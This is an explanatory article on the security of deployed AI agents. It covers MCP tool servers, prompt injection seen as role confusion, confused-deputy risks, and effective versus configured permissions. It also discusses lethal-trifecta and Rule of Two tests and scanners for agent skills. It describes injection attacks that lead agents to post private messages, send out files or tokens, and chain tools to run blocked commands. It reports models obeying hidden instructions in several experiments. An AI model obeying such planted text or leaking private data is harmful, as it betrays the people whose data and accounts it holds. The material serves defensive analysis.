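# How remote tools, chat channels and mail change what an AI agent can do after deployment

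## Tools, messages and permissions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run by a program that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Without tools, a language model only produces text. A user who asks it to reschedule a meeting gets a list of steps and has to carry them out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of such a model as its hands. With tools, the model's output can trigger those steps directly.

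The host is the program around the model, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It passes text to the model, checks the output for requests to use a tool, carries out those requests and passes the results back. A tool is any function the host can run for the model, such as a mailbox search or a command that posts a message. The model only writes text and never accesses a mailbox or a file directly. The host acts on that text with whatever credentials (passwords and access keys) it holds.

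The running example from here on is an office assistant that works for one employee of a company. It has four connections:

| Connection | Who runs the tool | What the assistant can read | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The company | The employee's mailbox, including mail from strangers | Send mail in the employee's name |
| Team chat | The company | Channels the employee belongs to | Post in those channels |
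| Shared drive | The company | Files the employee can open | Nothing further: the tool only reads |
| Document converter | An outside vendor | Whatever the vendor's server returns | Send a file to the vendor for conversion |

The host prompts the employee before it sends mail to an address outside the company, but it runs every other call without a prompt. That includes calls to the converter, which sends a file out of the company on every use, even though it looks like a harmless utility.

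### From a request to a tool call and back

Suppose the employee types: "Make a PDF of the supplier's contract on the shared drive and mail it to Dana." Dana is a colleague.

1. The host assembles the model's input: the company's standing instructions, the definitions of all the tools, the conversation so far and the new request.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a piece of text in a fixed format. In the interface that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers to programmers, a call consists mainly of the tool's name and its input, for instance `get_weather` with the location "San Francisco, CA". Here it would be the name of the drive tool and the name of the contract file.
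3. The host reads the call, compares it with the approval rules and runs it.
4. The host adds the contract's text to the input and runs the model again. In Anthropic's interface this result travels back inside a new message with the role "user", the same role that carries the employee's own words.
5. The model writes a call to the converter, then one to the mail tool. The loop ends when the output contains no further call, only a reply to the employee.

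That makes three tool calls and four runs of the model. From the second run on, the input includes a contract that the supplier wrote, and the model chooses the remaining calls based on that input.

### Where the tools come from

Hosts once needed a separate connector for every service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard that lets hosts discover and call tools on separate servers. Its maintainers report close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

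The host sends a server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. When the model picks a tool, the host sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the expected input and optional annotations about the tool's behaviour. The server's operator writes the entire definition, and the list of tools may change over time.

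The host then merges the tools of all its servers into one registry for the model, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The registry therefore contains both the vendor's description of the converter and the company's description of its own mail tool.

A server can be local or remote. A local server runs as a process on the same machine as the host and typically serves only that host, such as a server that gives Claude Desktop access to the files on a laptop. A remote server runs on its operator's computers, and many hosts reach it over the network. A company using a local server can inspect its code, which stays the same until a person or an automatic updater replaces it. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time without changing anything on the company's machines. Local servers are also risky because they may run with broad access to the machine.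 In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) relay a warning that people often confuse local and remote servers and so misjudge what a server can reach.

The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keep the full conversation with the host and prevent servers from accessing one another's data, so the converter should receive the contract and nothing from the mailbox. But this isolation does not cover what servers send back. Text from the converter's server is combined with text from every other source, and the model chooses its mail calls based on all of it.

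### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The settings, tool definitions, tool results and messages all become part of that sequence. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes how one widely used interface builds a system prompt, the opening block of instructions, from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the deployer's own system prompt. In Anthropic's template, the tool definitions come before the deployer's instructions. If the office assistant ran on this interface, the vendor's description of its converter would therefore come before the company's own rules. Anthropic's pricing reflects this single sequence, as *Tool use (function calling)* lists tool names, descriptions, schemas, calls and results among the tokens that a customer pays for. OpenAI also supplies a program that converts messages into tokens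 for its open models.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an agent operating a browser or a desktop may also receive the user's intent, harmless interface text, deceptive prompts and the output of a compromised tool in one stream of observations.

Developers use special tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. They train the model to rank these roles, so that it treats tool output as information rather than as commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well the tags work inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each role's tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activations which tag a passage carried. Since the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only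 the effect of the tags. The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still assigned 76 to 88 per cent probability to "user" and never more than 20 per cent to "tool", so the way the text sounded had more effect than its tag.

The same team linked this to behaviour. They hid one fixed command, to send out a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it over 1,000 attempts. The agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most. These figures are a poor guide to how often agents fail in practice, because Ye and colleagues chose the wordings to produce a wide spread. In a separate test with a plain injected command, five of six models obeyed in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts and the sixth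 in 26 per cent. The team thinks models have memorised familiar attacks without learning to track where text comes from, which would explain why good scores on known attacks carry over poorly to new phrasings. The models date from 2025 and the classifiers covered only mid-sized ones, so the numbers for current models may well differ.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that better training will eliminate prompt injection, in which a model treats text supplied as data as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares the problem with an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately, so that the database engine never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts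 the next token from all the tokens before it, and David C concludes that a complete fix may never come. Ye and colleagues are more open to one, if training or design can make the roles of different text distinct inside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidate methods, including typed regions of input and blocks that the model cannot execute. It also describes today's delimiters and role labels as useful, but not as a hard boundary. These sources disagree about future models, but anyone deploying an agent now has to assume that any text in its input may work as an instruction.

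### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in the agent's input that the model follows as an instruction, although its author has no authority to instruct the model. The term dates from 2022. The author does not need access to the system. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

In the office assistant, the supplier's contract could contain a sentence telling any software that reads it to post the latest message from the finance department in a certain chat channel. If the model reads this sentence while handling the employee's request for a PDF and complies, it writes an ordinary call to the chat tool. The tool is on the host's list, the credentials are valid and no rule requires approval, so the host posts the message. The supplier has no account at the company but has used the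 employee's, without any password leaking or any program malfunctioning.

Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that is misled by a party without it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler there had a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using to open a given file.

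Hardy's remedy was to give the program a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass. The compiler could then have distinguished the user's authority from its own. A language model can't reliably tell whose authority a piece of text carries, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

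### Configured and effective permissions

The approval rule in the example covers outgoing mail, so it did not stop the contract from getting out through chat. Someone who read only the settings would have found a sensible rule about sending things to outsiders, but the settings do not show everything the agent can bring about.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) distinguishes permission from authority for computer systems in general. A program's permissions are the actions it may perform on objects it can access directly, while its authority includes every effect it can cause, even through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, Bob still has authority to read it as long as Alice sends him copies. Alan Karp gave a shorter example in a mailing-list exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). If you have permission to call a service, and the service updates a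 database in response, you have the authority to make that update.

For an agent, the configured permissions are the tools, credentials and approval rules in its settings. The effective permissions are what the agent can in fact read and cause at a given time. They depend on the settings and also on the external context, meaning everything the agent reads at run time that its deployer did not write:

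$$E(t) = f(C, X(t))$$

Here $C$ stands for the configured permissions, $X(t)$ for the external context at time $t$, and $E(t)$ for the effective permissions. The function $f$ stands for the model, the host and the systems they act on. Only $X$ carries a time, so $E$ can change while $C$ stays exactly as the reviewer left it. (A new version of the model changes $f$, which is a further way for $E$ to move.)

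A colleague might add a consultant from another firm to a project channel whose twelve members are all employees. The channel's member list, which the assistant reads through the chat tool, then includes an outsider, and the assistant's next post there reaches that person without an approval prompt. Nobody meant any harm or opened the assistant's settings. The assistant can also lose an ability that its settings still list, for example if the vendor takes the converter offline.

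Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, reach a similar formulation for agents that keep changing after a user has authorised them. They track an agent's state over time, including its model, memory, tools and task phase, and argue that the range of effects it can cause may grow even if its permissions stay the same. They also distinguish the effects a tool call requests from those it produces. For example, the host may log a request to convert one contract, while the vendor's server converts it and keeps a copy. Checking requests reliably limits an agent's effects only if every effect produced is among those requested.

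A stranger's mail can change $E(t)$ even though the assistant could already send and post messages, because it changes which effects an outsider can try to trigger today. It doesn't change the worst case. All the effects possible in any context that could arise under the settings $C$ together form an upper bound, which no single message can raise. A designer needs this bound, and whoever is responsible for the running agent needs both the bound and the current value of $E(t)$.

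The bound on what an agent can do is harder to infer from its settings than it looks. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) works out something close to this bound for three coding agents. For each fixed configuration, it checks which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, some permitted state of the running system would allow. OpenCode, one of the three, has a planning mode that blocks its ordinary file-editing tool, but this mode allowed the same 537 outcomes as building mode because the agent could still edit files through shell commands. Gemini CLI's planning mode also removes the shell, which reduced the number of allowed outcomes from 552 to 76.

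The office assistant's drive tool can only read files. The assistant therefore cannot delete files on the shared drive if none of its other three connections can write there. Whether the converter can do so depends partly on the vendor.

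## Listing what an agent can do on a given day

A list of an agent's effective permissions describes the running system on one date. It therefore starts from the tools the host offers the model that day and uses the settings only as a cross-check. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "reachable surface" for most of what belongs on the list: the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Making the list takes five steps:

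1. List the tools the host offers the model, and the credentials behind each one.
2. List every source the agent reads, and who can write to it.
3. List the outbound routes, meaning every tool or feature through which data can leave the agent's trusted setting.
4. Pair each private source with each outbound route.
5. Mark every item that someone else can change without the deployer doing anything.

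For the office assistant, every step except the pairing fits into one table:

| Connection | Credential | Who can write what the assistant reads | Outbound route | What others can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The employee's mail account | Anyone who has the address | Sending mail | The contents of the mailbox |
| Team chat | The employee's chat account | Every member of each channel | Posting in chat | Messages, members and the channels the employee belongs to |
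| Shared drive | The employee's drive account | Colleagues, and outsiders whose documents colleagues save | None | Files, and which folders the employee can open |
| Document converter | A key from the vendor | The vendor | Text passed to the converter | The tools, their descriptions and the code behind them |

The first column should list the tools that each server currently returns for a `tools/list` request, since the company's own records may be out of date. Each action needs its own line. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it exposes, because searching tickets carries less risk than administering the ticket system.

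The credential matters because it may allow more than the tool does. Suppose the drive tool only reads files but signs in with the employee's full account. An update to the tool could then let the assistant delete files. A read-only credential would prevent that even after the update.

For the sources, the useful question is who wrote the text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides the reading tools of a mail agent on this basis: contacts and drafts count as trusted because the mail program manages them, while received mail and attachments count as untrusted. One connection can therefore need two lines. The drive is harder to classify, because the supplier's contract came from outside even though a colleague saved it. Tool definitions belong on the list of sources too, and so does any memory that the agent keeps between sessions. (The office assistant keeps none.)

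It is easy to miss some outbound routes. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the possible routes "almost limitless". Any tool that can make a web request can send stolen text in it, even if the request only loads an image. A link can also send stolen text when the user clicks it. The office assistant's host shows replies as plain text without images or links, which leaves three routes.

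Tool descriptions are a reasonable first guide to what an agent can do, but lists based on them tend to be too long. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers into those that read outside text, those that read private data and those that send data out. A language model and human reviewers used the descriptions to identify 5,666 tools as potentially risky, but the team could confirm only 1,062 of these by running them in a real host. Part of the gap arose because about 30 per cent of the servers required hard-to-get accounts on outside services and couldn't be tested properly, so the confirmed number understates what the tools can do.

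The last column of the table shows which parts of the list will go out of date first. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read data today but offers a write action after an update.

### From nine flows to sixteen

The assistant has three private sources (mail, chat and the drive) and three outbound routes (sending mail, posting in chat and passing text to the converter). Each pair is a flow, meaning one way for private material to get out:

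$$3 \text{ sources} \times 3 \text{ routes} = 9 \text{ flows}$$

A flow can start and end in the same connection. Forwarding a private mail is a flow from mail to mail, and quoting a closed channel in a larger one is a flow from chat to chat. The host's approval prompt for outside mail covers only the three flows that end in sent mail, so the other six have no prompt.

Now two things happen in the same week. The vendor adds a tool that publishes a document at a public link, and the host picks it up automatically. A colleague adds the employee, and with them the assistant, to a private channel about a planned merger. That channel counts as a source of its own, because its members expect its contents to stay there. The assistant now has four sources and four routes:

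$$4 \times 4 = 16$$

The number of flows without any prompt has doubled from six to twelve, although the settings file has not changed. The link tool alone would have added three flows, and the channel alone another three. The seventh new flow leads from the merger channel to a public link. Neither the vendor nor the colleague could have predicted it, because each knew about only one end.

The count depends on how finely someone divides the list. Counting each chat channel separately would give a much higher number for the same assistant. The count is therefore most useful for comparing one agent at different dates, using the same divisions.

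A review has to pair tools across servers. Zhao and colleagues found only two servers in their collection that offered all three kinds of tool, so a review of one server at a time would pass almost everything. They built ten chains of three tools, nine of which crossed servers, and planted an instruction in a web page or mail that the first tool would read. In nine of the ten chains, private data reached the attacker in at least one of ten attempts.

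The chains that worked did so in between one and eight of every ten attempts. The one that never worked combined a web crawler, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think that models are harder to lead from one tool to another when the tools are largely unrelated. They also turned off approval prompts. In a separate test, two of seven models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, resisted every attempt. A flow's presence on the list therefore shows that a path exists, but gives little indication of how likely anyone is to get data through it.

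Tools on a single server can also be combined to do things that one of them would refuse to do. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deletion. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a file with the first tool, then run the file with the second, which checks only the command it receives. The paper's scanner produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws across 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of these involved a combination of tools.

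Most of those reports are unchecked, but the team tested 150 by hand and confirmed 19 of 20 combinations and 105 of 130 single-tool flaws. The final tool did not produce the effect by itself in any of the 19 confirmed combinations, so checking each tool separately would have missed them. Checking combinations is hard with many tools because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools.

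### Two quick tests

Two rules of thumb are faster than making a full list. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, calls the first the "lethal trifecta". An agent has it if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can then use prompt injection to steal the data. The office assistant has all three through its mail connection alone, and anyone can mail it an instruction. Willison advises users to avoid the combination, because vendors can fix leaks in their own products but not in a mix of tools that a user has put together.

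Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta illustrates the choices with Email-Bot, a mail assistant much like the one here. Its developer can drop A by letting the bot read only mail from trusted senders, drop B by running it without real data, or restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

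Filtering mail alone would not remove property A from the office assistant. Supplier documents on the drive would still come from outside, and the converter's description is in the model's input in every session. Unless the company trusts the vendor, the assistant therefore has A before it opens any mail. Removing B would make the assistant useless. That leaves removing C, which would mean extending the approval prompt from outside mail to chat posts and converter calls. Meta concedes that this can fail too, since a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

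The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) notes in *New prompt injection papers*, so an instruction to delete the employee's mail falls outside it. The Rule of Two covers such harms with the words "change state". Willison objected that Meta's diagram originally labelled any combination of two properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things can do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter to its user. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply holds up, but it means that someone has to decide which systems matter before applying the rule.

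Both tests also assume an attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes two leaks that happen without one. In the first, an agent loads passwords while fixing a program and later includes them in an outgoing mail. In the second, an agent with persistent memory retrieves one user's private budget and reveals it to another user in a later session. An agent could satisfy the Rule of Two in each of those sessions. The pairing step would catch the problem if the list of sources includes the memory.

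Neither test helps much in tracking an agent over time. The office assistant fails both whether it has nine flows or sixteen, so someone who relied on them would not notice that week's changes.

### Keeping the list as a file

Companies already keep software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar list for agents. Its example entry for an MCP server includes a version number, a fingerprint of the code and permissions such as reading one folder. The survey offers no tool for producing such a list and notes that no standards body has ratified the format.

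Dutta and Moharir (2026) built a working version in *AgentRiskBOM*. Their file format records an agent's owner and purpose, its model, fingerprints of its prompts, and the source, permissions and side effects of each tool. It also has fields for memory, data sources, the scope of credentials, approval rules, links to other agents and logging. A small program computes a risk score from these fields and compares two versions of the file.

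The comparison is meant to detect agentic authority drift, Dutta and Moharir's term for a deployment-level change "in what an agent is able or permitted to do". This can happen while the model, code and list of software components look the same, for instance through a new tool with write access, a broader credential or a weaker approval rule. In a wider sense, drift is any change in a tool, data source or audience after review, whether or not anyone meant harm. A new member in a chat channel is drift in this wider sense, but none of the format's main field groups covers channel membership.

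To test the comparison program, Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in their format and made up to three random changes to each file. They added tools, expanded permissions, raised the agent's autonomy, made its memory more persistent, disabled logging, removed approval steps or switched the model's provider. The program found all 33 changes and identified the type of each. Every change was to a field that the program compares, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. The researchers describe it as complete recall for changes the format can represent and make no stronger claim about finding vulnerabilities.

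They also used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check which risks a reader could notice from the file. Their format had the necessary fields for every applicable category, while an ordinary software bill of materials had them for 10.5 per cent. They designed the format around such risks, so this result mostly confirms that the older lists lack these fields. The risk score needs more work, because a second scoring formula ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but put only 46 per cent of them in the same risk band.

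The main limitation is that the file contains only what someone declares. If the vendor adds its link tool and nobody updates the assistant's file, the program compares two identical files and reports no change.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works from an agent's source code, so it doesn't need hand-written declarations. It produces a graph of agents, tools, memory and approval rules, with links showing which of these can pass control or data to others. In one example, a research agent has only a web search tool but can hand its work to a second agent that can send mail. A list of the research agent's own tools would omit sending mail, but the graph includes it, along with the approval rule that applies to it.

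In 5,399 real programs, Wang and colleagues found 238 cases in which untrusted text could reach a powerful tool. Their method covers programs built on five common frameworks, but not finished products such as Claude Code. It also wouldn't find the vendor's new link tool, because the code for a remote connection typically contains the server's address but not the tools the server will offer later. Finding that tool requires a new request to the server.

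### Listing by task

A single task needs far fewer flows than the nine the assistant could carry out over a whole day. The request to convert the supplier's contract and mail it to Dana involves one private source and two outbound routes, which makes two flows, and the employee asked for both.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software can produce such a short list automatically. The study used 600 synthetic tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a set of 15. Three mechanisms narrow those 15. A fixed list sets which permissions each department may ever use. A classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, reads a task's description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Three rules forbid risky pairs of permissions,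 such as reading a database and making web requests, except in departments whose work requires both.

The measure of success gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31, and reports how much of that weight each mechanism removes on average. These are the results on the 100 tasks that the classifier had not seen:

| Mechanism | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
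|---|---|---|
| Department list | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department list and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounts for nearly all of the reduction in permissions, but more than a fifth of tasks would fail or have to ask for more access. The measure also counts permissions removed wrongly, so a classifier that withheld everything would score 100 per cent. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a limit of 10 per cent for tasks that lose a permission they need, and a minimum for precision. No configuration met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, came closer to the limit, at 11 per cent in the main comparison, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the small classifier.

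The rules about pairs changed nothing when the classifier worked, so Noyan also tested them without it, as if an attacker had got past it. In that test, the rules removed between 11.5 and 13.6 per cent of the weight in three departments' lists and blocked 6, 22 and 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data department had the highest share of blocked tasks because 28 of its 90 tasks needed web requests. None of the 28 had to read an uploaded file, but the department's list allowed both actions, so a rule removed web requests.

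Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both halves of the forbidden pair. Cutting every pair on the list of the office assistant's nine flows would likewise stop a lot of ordinary work. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent runs and stepping in only when it tries to use the second half of a pair, but has not yet built that version.

All 600 tasks were legitimate. An attacker who can influence the task description could lead the classifier to grant too much, but Noyan leaves testing this to future work.

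## What a review of settings before deployment can and cannot show

Before a company deploys the office assistant, someone usually does a static review, which means reviewing the assistant without running it. The reviewer reads the settings file, the scope of each credential (the actions a service allows with that credential), the source code of any tools the company runs itself, and the version numbers of the software packages those tools depend on.

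This review works well for problems that already exist in those files. The reviewer could notice that the drive tool's credential allows more than the tool needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives three more examples for an agent that queries customer records and sends mail. A scan could find that the mail tool keeps no structured log, that the customer query has no step for a person to approve it first, and that the mail tool is unsigned and has no fixed version. Without a fixed version, the next installation may bring in code that nobody has reviewed.

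Source code can also contradict a tool's description. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that writes text to a file, as its description says, but also passes the size of that text to a metrics module. A program can find this by scanning the code and listing every operation that touches files or the network. The list covers all possible runs, but it can't show which file the tool will write in a particular run, because the path is only supplied when the tool is called. Adam and colleagues therefore add small sandboxes inside the tool that check each operation just before it runs.

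Nian and colleagues report that an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects returned 617 findings, 64 per cent of which concerned tools that accept whatever input the model writes. The scanner gave only 134 findings its highest confidence rating, so there may be far fewer real flaws.

Nian and colleagues are mainly interested in whether a company can later reconstruct what an agent did and check it against a policy. A static review can show that some of these checks will be impossible. For example, if the log format has no field for the person who approved a mail, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the approval rule. But a format with all the right fields doesn't guarantee that the running agent will fill them in. Nian and colleagues therefore treat detection before deployment as partial evidence only, and combine it with controls that intercept actions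 while the agent runs and methods that reconstruct events afterwards.

### Three scanners and one set of skills

Settings are easiest to review when everything to be reviewed arrives in one package, as it mostly does with an agent skill. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when it needs them for a task. The bundle is on disk before the agent uses it, so a scanner can read all of it.

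*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, as they stood on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services over the files. A static analyser searches the text and code for patterns such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector relies partly on a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and declared capabilities are risky. The registry then gives all three results, along with information such as where the skill came from, to another language model, which rates the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

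| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share flagged of 25,504 rated suspicious | Share flagged of 206 rated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analyser | 4,434 | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 75.3% | 6.8% |

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69 per cent of the collection. Part of the disagreement arises because SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, far more than the other two. VirusTotal and the static analyser make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers. Of the 9,073 skills that either of them flagged, both flagged 586, about 6 per cent.

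Koc and colleagues think the scanners disagree because they inspect different things. Antivirus engines recognise known malware in bundled code, while SkillSpector checks for excessive authority and poor disclosure. One skill, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controlled a Roku television device as intended but also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without clearly disclosing this. It contained no malware, but the registry rated it suspicious.

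The released ratings come from a model rather than human reviewers, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy, and doesn't establish which scanner is best. It still gives a good reason not to rely on a clean result from just one scanner. All three together missed 50 of the 206 skills rated malicious, and the registry caught those 50 through provenance and moderation records. None of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs.

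### Skills that leak only in combination

Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, built a scanner that examines skills separately and together. They ran it on 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain any. Examining the skills separately produced 59 findings. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of these and rated one as high severity, 11 as medium and 41 as low. The researchers found no sign of malicious intent in the affected skills.

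The joint examination found two more flaws, involving four skills that had no findings when examined individually. One flaw involves a skill that retrieves old conversations and a skill that posts to Slack, a workplace chat service. The first must read private history to do its job, and the second must send messages. When an agent has both, an outsider's text stored in an old conversation can cause the agent to send that history out.

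Gandhi and colleagues tested this with unmodified copies of both skills and an invented conversation history. The history included a web page on which an attacker had hidden an instruction, followed by a private pricing decision and a fake billing key. Both agents could run shell commands without approval. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the hidden instruction and sent an unauthorised Slack request in 2 of 12 runs. In the other ten it refused and told the user about the attack. GLM-5 followed the instruction in 7 of 12 runs. The second flaw arose from combining a feed reader with a diagnostic skill that holds an access token. The token reached the attacker in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

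These are small samples, and the scanner found only two flaws among 1,587 skills. It also treated the whole collection as if one user had installed it, so few real users would have either pair. The Slack flaw still matters for a reviewer, because someone reviewing each skill as it arrived would have had no reason to reject either one. The two skills share no file and neither calls the other, so the scanner's fixed rules found no connection between them. A language model proposed the link after reading both sets of instructions.

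Combinations of actions can also leak data without an attacker. Adam and colleagues saw Claude Haiku 4.5 copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and later publish the project, both at the user's request. A fixed rule could prevent this only by banning something broad, such as all network access, and the researchers expect users would quickly turn such a rule off.

### When the settings contain only an address

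The office assistant's settings for the document converter contain only the address of the vendor's server and a key for using it. A reviewer who approves this entry is approving only an address, because the vendor decides what the server does.

The reviewer could ask for the source code, but many vendors keep theirs private, and even when the code is published, the server may be running something else. Adam and colleagues propose that the vendor's server send the host a summary of what its code can do, backed by remote attestation, a technical proof that the summary was made from the program on the server. This requires the vendor's cooperation, and they don't consider threats from a compromised server machine.

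Skills can contain addresses too. To estimate how much their scanner overlooks, Gandhi and colleagues had analysts review 52 skills by hand. The analysts found nine flaws, eight of which the scanner had also found. In the ninth, a skill manager downloaded text from a registry during installation, and that text became standing instructions for the agent in later sessions. The instructions were not in the package that the scanner read.

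Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had the same problem years earlier. Outside developers can write voice applications for Alexa, called skills. Each skill has a configuration stored with Amazon, which lists the phrases it responds to, and a back end, the program that produces the answers. The back end may run on the developer's own server. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues studied Amazon's certification process and 90,194 skills they collected in January 2020. Before publication, Amazon tested whether a skill worked as described, whether its privacy link worked and whether its server rejected improperly signed requests. Developers had to get a skill certified again if they later changed its configuration, including the phrases, but not if they changed its back end.

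The researchers published their own skill to show how a developer could get around certification. The developer registers a "dormant intent", which lets the skill receive sensitive information such as a phone number, but writes a back end that never requests it. After certification, the developer changes the back end to request it.

Amazon could catch unused intents by looking for them. Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, found a method that is harder to spot. A number-guessing game needs an intent that accepts numbers, and after approval its developer can use the same intent to collect phone numbers. Le and colleagues also found that Amazon kept testing recently certified skills for a while after publication, but only at intervals, and it did not detect that the researchers' test skills had changed their behaviour.

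Certification did catch problems that were visible at the time of review. Amazon rejected one of the researchers' test skills, which offered users kind words but asked for a phone number, because the number was unrelated to the skill's purpose.

ChatGPT plugins, which connected OpenAI's chatbot to outside services, followed a similar pattern. Each plugin had a short file describing it to the user and the model, and a specification of the requests it accepted. The developer hosted and updated the service behind the plugin. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) warned that platforms could not simply trust plugins from arbitrary third parties, and that plugins interact with users and the platform in natural language, which can be interpreted imprecisely.

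A remote MCP server gives its operator more freedom than Alexa gave developers. Amazon held the configuration and could at least notice when it changed. The server's operator can change both the tool descriptions and the code after approval, whether or not many do.

### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this general flaw time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, but an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one before the program writes to it.

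*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to agents, whose tool calls have time between them. The office assistant might read the member list of a project channel, find only employees and then post a confidential figure. If a colleague adds the consultant between these two calls, the figure reaches an outsider even though the check was correct when the assistant made it.

To see how common such gaps are, Lilienthal and Hong examined by hand the correct sequence of tool calls for 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, each of which needs at least two calls. In 56 of the tasks, a later call depended on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. Nobody attacked the agents, so this is a count of opportunities for attack. Gaps of this kind also exist outside simulations. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research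 for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites a follow-up study of ten open-source browser agents, which found that web pages can change between an agent's plan and its action.

Lilienthal and Hong cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds by merging pairs of chat tools into single operations. Finding the risky pairs automatically was much harder. Their detector, which used only the tools' descriptions, recognised 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the original tasks and 14 per cent of those their agent planned. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the gap between check and use comes from the separate calls, not the model.

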